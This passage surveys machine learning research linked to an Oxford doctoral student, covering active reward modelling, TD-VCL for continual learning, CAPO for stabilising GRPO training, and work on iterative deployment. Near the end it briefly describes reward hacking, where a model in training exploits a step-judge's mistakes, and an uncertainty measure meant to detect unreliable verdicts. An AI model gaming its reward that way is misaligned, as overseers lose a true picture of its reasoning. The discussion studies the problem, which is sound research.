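The closest in spirit comes from Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*. They compared eight selection methods, including BatchBALD, on two datasets of helpful and harmless answers, with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best were two versions of D-optimal design, a classical method from statistics. It looks for a batch that maximises

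det( Σ p(1 − p) · δδᵀ )

where δ is the difference between the two answers' representations in the reward model's last layer, and p is the predicted preference. The factor p(1 − p) favours close contests, since it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.09 when p is 0.9. The determinant is large when the differences point in many directions. D-optimal design thus combines informative comparisons with variety, as BAL-PM does, but it measures variety in the answers as well.

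The other methods, including BatchBALD, were less stable. Shen and colleagues also found that their methods did better with small batches and frequent retraining, which takes only minutes for a small network on fixed representations. They used existing reward models in place of human labellers, so their results don't show how the methods handle real human disagreement.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) question whether the goal should be to reduce uncertainty everywhere. If the aim is to know which answer is better, a pair with a clear winner needs no more labels, even if it is uncertain how much better the winner is. They concentrate labels on near-ties and report better results than D-optimal design and other methods.

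Their argument applies to BALD too. Two adapters that predict 0.7 and 0.99 agree on the winner but score 0.14 bits, while two that predict 0.45 and 0.55 disagree but score less than 0.01. Choosing the first case over the second is reasonable when the measure is log-likelihood, as it was for BAL-PM, because the probability is much less certain in the first case. It is less suitable for someone who only needs the ranking.

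### Later evidence on language models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the step that the BAL-PM paper left out. They cite that paper as a precedent for their uncertainty estimates, which come from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection method picked two, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then used the labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

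The gains over the untrained starting point were as follows. The fine-tuned score is an average over four benchmarks.

| How the method picks two answers | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaQwen: one from a large model, one from a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS: one probably good, one probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
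| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax was about as good as random choice for the reward model and clearly worse for fine-tuning. DeltaQwen did well at fine-tuning but badly at reward modelling. Melikidze and colleagues explain that DPO learns best from pairs with a clear gap in quality, while older methods often compare two strong answers. Their two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did well at both tasks and matched or beat earlier approaches with as little as one-sixth of the data.

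This is the strongest reason for caution about BAL-PM's result, since labels that work well for training a preference model may work poorly for training a language model. But it doesn't show that BAL-PM would fail. ActiveUltraFeedback labels one pair for every prompt, so favouring new prompts would have no effect. The results also come from DPO, whereas BAL-PM's preference model would normally guide reinforcement learning.

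Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) criticize BAL-PM more directly in *ActiveDPO*. They class it as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees and object that it measures uncertainty with a model other than the one being trained. ActiveDPO instead uses the language model's own gradients to find pairs unlike those the model has already learned from.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small model on different data, then trained both on the same three sets of preferences. One set was the best for one copy and the worst for the other. This supports choosing labels for a particular model, but a company that wants one preference model to guide several language models may prefer labels that don't depend on any of them.

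In their main experiments, on Reddit TL;DR and a question-answering dataset, choosing what to label with ActiveDPO led to higher-scoring answers than choosing at random or with two other active methods. The same kind of reward model both supplied the labels and scored the answers, so the scores may partly reflect its quirks. The researchers also note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models.

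*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new answers during training and a judge model compares them. Its active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in quality. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection.

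Active selection did help where training was unstable. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained for harmlessness against two of the judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with the other, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Each average covers three runs whose results vary enormously, which suggests that a few runs collapsed.

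Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. That could also limit how much BAL-PM helps, but they tested only one active method and say that diversity-based methods might behave differently. The extra time is also weak evidence about BAL-PM, which selects from a fixed pool and doesn't have to generate new answers.

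Most of these studies replaced human labellers with models, which are cheaper and more consistent. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) shows that this substitution can change the results. On simulated control tasks, its active method often beat random choice when the labels were artificial, but with labels from crowd workers, no method's active version beat its random one. BAL-PM, by contrast, achieved its savings on choices made by people.

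## Continual learning and the training of reasoning models at Oxford, since 2024

In continual learning, a model learns tasks in the order they arrive, whereas in active learning it chooses its data. Neural networks trained on successive tasks tend to lose their skill at earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024) propose a remedy called TD-VCL in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025.

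### How errors build up from task to task

In principle, Bayesian statistics already solves the problem. The posterior after one task becomes the starting point for the next:

posterior after task t ∝ posterior after task t−1 × likelihood of task t's data

With exact posteriors, nothing would be lost and the learner could throw the old data away. For a neural network the exact posterior is out of reach, so Variational Continual Learning (VCL), a 2018 method, uses an approximation q that gives every weight a bell curve with its own mean and spread. For each new task, VCL maximises

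log p(D_t) − KL( q_t ‖ q_{t−1} )

where log p(D_t) is the log-likelihood of the new data, averaged over q_t, and the KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term fits the new task. The second penalises moving away from the previous approximation, which is the only record of the old tasks. If q_3 gets task 2 slightly wrong, q_4 is tied to that mistake, adds one of its own and passes both on.

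TD-VCL ties each approximation to several earlier ones. With two, the objective is

log p(D_t) + ½ log p(D_{t−1}) − ½ KL( q_t ‖ q_{t−1} ) − ½ KL( q_t ‖ q_{t−2} )

An error in q_{t−1} now affects only half of the penalty. But q_{t−2} dates from before task t−1, so the other half pulls towards a network that was not trained on that task. The extra half-weighted likelihood makes up for this by reusing some of that task's data. If the earlier approximations were exact, the old and new objectives would have the same solution.

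A second version gives older approximations less weight, multiplying the weight by λ for each step back. With λ = 0.5 and two approximations, the penalty for the newer one has a weight of 2/3 and the penalty for the older one has a weight of 1/3.

TD-VCL is named after temporal-difference learning, a standard RL technique that estimates the value of a state by adding the next few rewards to an existing estimate of all later rewards. Averaging the results for different numbers of steps balances noise in the rewards against errors in the existing estimate. In TD-VCL, the log-likelihoods of recent tasks replace the rewards, and an old posterior replaces the existing estimate. Melo and colleagues prove that their objective is a weighted average of the same form, though TD-VCL is not an RL algorithm.

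### What TD-VCL gained and what it costs

The main test, PermutedMNIST-Hard, has ten tasks. Each requires a small network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels are shuffled in a new fixed order. A method may keep only 200 examples from each of the two most recent tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy after ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the current task | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training with stored examples | 0.51 |
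| VCL | 0.78 |
| VCL with stored examples | 0.81 |
| TD-VCL, equal weights | 0.88 |
| TD-VCL, decaying weights | 0.89 |

TD-VCL uses stored examples too, so 0.81 is the fairer comparison. The difference is largest on the earliest tasks. After all ten tasks, the two TD-VCL versions still scored about 80–85% on the first, compared with 50–60% for the two VCL versions. On two harder sets of photographs, TD-VCL led plain VCL by less, scoring 0.71 against 0.66 on one and 0.56 against 0.51 on the other.

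The method must store old posteriors, each with two numbers for every weight. The best setting on PermutedMNIST-Hard used up to eight of them, which take about 16 times the space of an ordinary network. With eight, the formula also requires data from up to seven earlier tasks, but the benchmark allows data from only two, so the experiment could only approximate the objective in the proofs.

The number of posteriors also has to be tuned. The best number ranged from 2 to 10 across the benchmarks, and exceeding it made results worse. All the networks were much smaller than language models. For larger networks, Melo and colleagues suggest approximating the posterior over only a small part of the parameters, as BAL-PM does with its adapters.

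### GRPO and the risk of collapse

Melo, Abate and Gal next worked on policy gradients, which Melo had earlier used to make robots run. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) introduces Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), a method for training reasoning models faster without making the training unstable. They presented the paper in 2026 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference.

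Here the policy is a language model that writes out solutions to mathematics problems and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 model made popular. GRPO replaces PPO's reward-predicting critic with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt:

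advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the sensible steps in a wrong solution. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

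Developers usually run GRPO cautiously, with a very low learning rate and a thousand or more answers per update. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate all those answers. Taking larger steps on fewer answers speeds up learning but risks policy collapse, in which a bad update makes the model produce bad answers that it then learns from.

GRPO inherits PPO's clip, which has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch. Melo and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the clip did not affect their training. When they instead reused each batch two or five times, the standard clip did not prevent collapse. Tighter clips and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model both helped, but they also held back learning.

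### How CAPO screens each token

A gradient gives the slope of the objective at the current parameters, and a large step can go well past the region where that slope holds. CAPO therefore also estimates curvature. For a proposed step Δ it computes

m_H = g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

m_F = ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here g is the gradient, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes. m_H combines them to predict how much the objective will change. The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters, so m_F predicts how far the policy will move.

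For a single parameter with a slope of 1 and a curvature of −4, a step of 0.1 gains 0.08, but a step of 1 loses 1. The second quantity matters because an update can barely change the expected reward but greatly change which answers the model writes next.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, each matrix would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. CAPO looks only at the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the text so far, h, into a score for every possible next token. One token's contribution to this layer's gradient is

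A · (e − π) ⊗ h

where A is the advantage, π lists the model's probabilities, and e has a 1 for the token that the model wrote and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If the model gave its token a probability of 0.95, the entry for that token in e − π is only 0.05. If it gave the token 0.05, the entry is 0.95. Unlikely tokens therefore push hardest, especially in answers with a large advantage.

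The learning rate matters even more. For a plain gradient step, m_F grows with the square of the learning rate, so a rate five times higher makes the predicted policy shift 25 times larger.

CAPO needs only the matrices' effect along the proposed step, so it never builds the matrices themselves. For each token, it works out the step that the optimizer would take in the last layer from that token alone, then computes m_H and m_F. In the main experiments, it kept a token if m_H was between −0.01 and 0.01 and m_F was no more than 0.0001. It masks the other tokens, leaving them out of the gradient, and uses the kept tokens for an ordinary GRPO update of the whole model. Selecting the tokens takes less than 3% of the time of a training step.

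### The test on mathematics problems

Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with five random seeds per method. The conservative setting used 1,152 answers per update, while the aggressive one used 96 and a learning rate five times higher.

In the aggressive setting, GRPO and two related methods improved quickly and then collapsed to well below the untrained model's accuracy, while CAPO stayed stable. It needed 30 times fewer completions than conservative GRPO on MATH, and 9 times fewer on the average of eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. It rejected at most about 8% of tokens early in training and less than 2% later. The same masking prevented collapse in the two related methods.

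The ninefold figure is the better guide to general benefit, because the MATH figure comes from accuracy during training on that dataset. Running time also fell by less than the number of completions. A full aggressive run generated one-twelfth as many completions as a conservative one but was only about six times faster, taking about four hours instead of a day.

Much of the gain comes from the aggressive setting, which CAPO makes usable. Melo and colleagues compared only two settings, and GRPO might have avoided collapse at one in between. They also did not compare CAPO with a simpler mask, such as one that drops very unlikely tokens. But there is some evidence that the quality of the estimate matters. When they replaced the model of the actual optimizer with a cruder one, CAPO still worked, but the two related methods collapsed again despite the masking.

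They acknowledge that the experiments were small, with 100 updates per run, and that the thresholds may need tuning for each problem. The best policy threshold differed by a factor of 100 between CAPO and the versions for the other two methods.

### How much the guarantee covers

CAPO comes with a theorem that an update changes the objective by at least

ω − C·√δ_F

where ω is a margin built into the lower threshold on m_H, and δ_F is the limit on m_F. If ω is large enough, every update is an improvement. The theorem, however, concerns the true shifts in the objective and the policy, as the paper acknowledges, while CAPO has only last-layer estimates of them.

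An appendix compares the policy estimates with shifts measured from samples. For single tokens, the rank correlation was 0.62 under GRPO and 0.46 under CAPO. Melo and colleagues argue that CAPO only has to separate large shifts from small ones, so it can work even if the estimates are wrong in scale. That is reasonable, but with correlations of this size, CAPO will miss some harmful tokens and reject some harmless ones.

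The constant C raises another difficulty. It grows as 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. GRPO in effect sets γ to 1, which makes the constant infinite. Another appendix replies with a version for answers of limited length T, in which

C = T · √( (T−1)(2T−1)/3 ) · ε

and ε is the largest possible advantage. This removes the infinity, but C still grows with the square of the length. For the experiments' maximum of 1,024 tokens, it is about 856,000 times ε. If ε is 1, the theorem would need a margin of more than 8,000 at CAPO's policy threshold, when the average reward can't rise by more than 1.

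The theorem also requires every accepted step to have a positive m_H, but the software accepts slightly negative values. The theorem therefore gives a reason to limit both shifts but does not guarantee that the updates in these experiments were improvements, so the evidence for CAPO comes from the training runs.

### Critics, step-by-step checking and repeated deployment

Melo also helped compare GRPO, which trains without a critic, with PPO, which normally uses one. *Learning Without Critics* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested them on five classic control tasks, including a half cheetah and a humanoid. PPO with a critic clearly beat every version without one, except on CartPole, a short task of balancing a pole. A critic can credit individual actions, while GRPO gives every action in an episode the same credit. The result doesn't apply directly to language models, because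 the control tasks had no prompts to group episodes by, so the study compared whichever episodes were running in parallel.

A model rewarded only for final answers can also reach the right one by bad reasoning. Developers therefore use a second model to judge each step, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT Entropy to detect when the judge's verdict is uncertain. The judge writes ten critiques of a step, each ending in a verdict, and the method computes the entropy of the averaged verdict. If the critiques put the chance of an error at 70% on average, the entropy is 0.88 bits.

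On 1,152 solution steps, CoT Entropy assigned higher uncertainty to a wrong verdict than to a right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The next best method reached 66%, a difference within the variation between runs. The measure could help identify steps that need rechecking, but it would miss many errors. Ye and colleagues did not test whether it prevents reward hacking during training.

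In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, including Melo and Gal, studied a less visible form of reinforcement learning. People post a language model's better answers online, and developers train the next model on them. The researchers imitated this cycle with planning puzzles, using a program to keep only valid plans. After five generations, a 4-billion-parameter model solved about three times as many tasks as the original in two domains and five times as many in the third. They tested the models on the same tasks that supplied the training data, so a lucky solution in one generation could help the next. But later models also found much longer plans, which suggests that they had done more than memorise old answers.

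Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on the selected answers is a special case of REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, with a reward of 1 for kept answers and 0 for the rest. When the public selects the answers, its choices act as a reward function that nobody specified. If people prefer to share answers that safety training discourages, the next model's training will work against that safety training. The experiment shows that selection alone can greatly change a model's abilities. It doesn't show selection working against safety training, since its program checked only whether plans were valid and how long they were.

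### Continued work with Brazilian colleagues

The critic study came from a group based largely at the Federal University of Goiás, and it lists Melo under a Brazilian research centre, AKCIT, as well as Oxford. Several of its members also worked with him on three other projects:

- Sliding Puzzles Gym, presented at ICML 2025, turns the 8-tile puzzle into a test of how well RL agents learn from images. The rules stay fixed while researchers vary the number and variety of pictures.
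- *InfoQuest* (2025) tests whether chatbots ask for missing information when a request is vague. All the models struggled, and often gave generic answers instead of asking.
- PREGU, from *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), stops a model's reasoning at the first point where its uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold, then searches for a better continuation. It matched or beat the method it builds on.

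Melo is the last author of the critic study and the first two of these projects, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. He seems to have kept a supervising role like the one he had at Deep Learning Brazil.

### Current position and statements on safety

In November 2026, OATML still listed Melo as a DPhil student, with no mention of a completed thesis or a new post. His 2023 CV gives the subject of his doctorate as reinforcement learning, Bayesian methods and large language models. On the OATML page, he says the agents he hopes to build need meaningful representations of the world, models that can remember and consider what might have happened, and policies that adapt quickly to unfamiliar situations.

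His statement of aims there includes the word "safe", which is missing from an almost identical sentence in his 2023 CV. His Oxford papers are all joint work, so he shares their statements on safety with his co-authors. In the TD-VCL paper, Melo, Abate and Gal call continual learning "crucial for developing safe autonomous learning agents", because an agent that forgets what it has learned could be dangerous when it acts in the physical or digital world. They also argue that models should be able to express their own uncertainty. The deployment paper contains the strongest warning. In it, Corrêa, Melo and their co-authors call the implicit reward a big safety risk and urge researchers to make studying it "a top priority", since people already use models trained this way.
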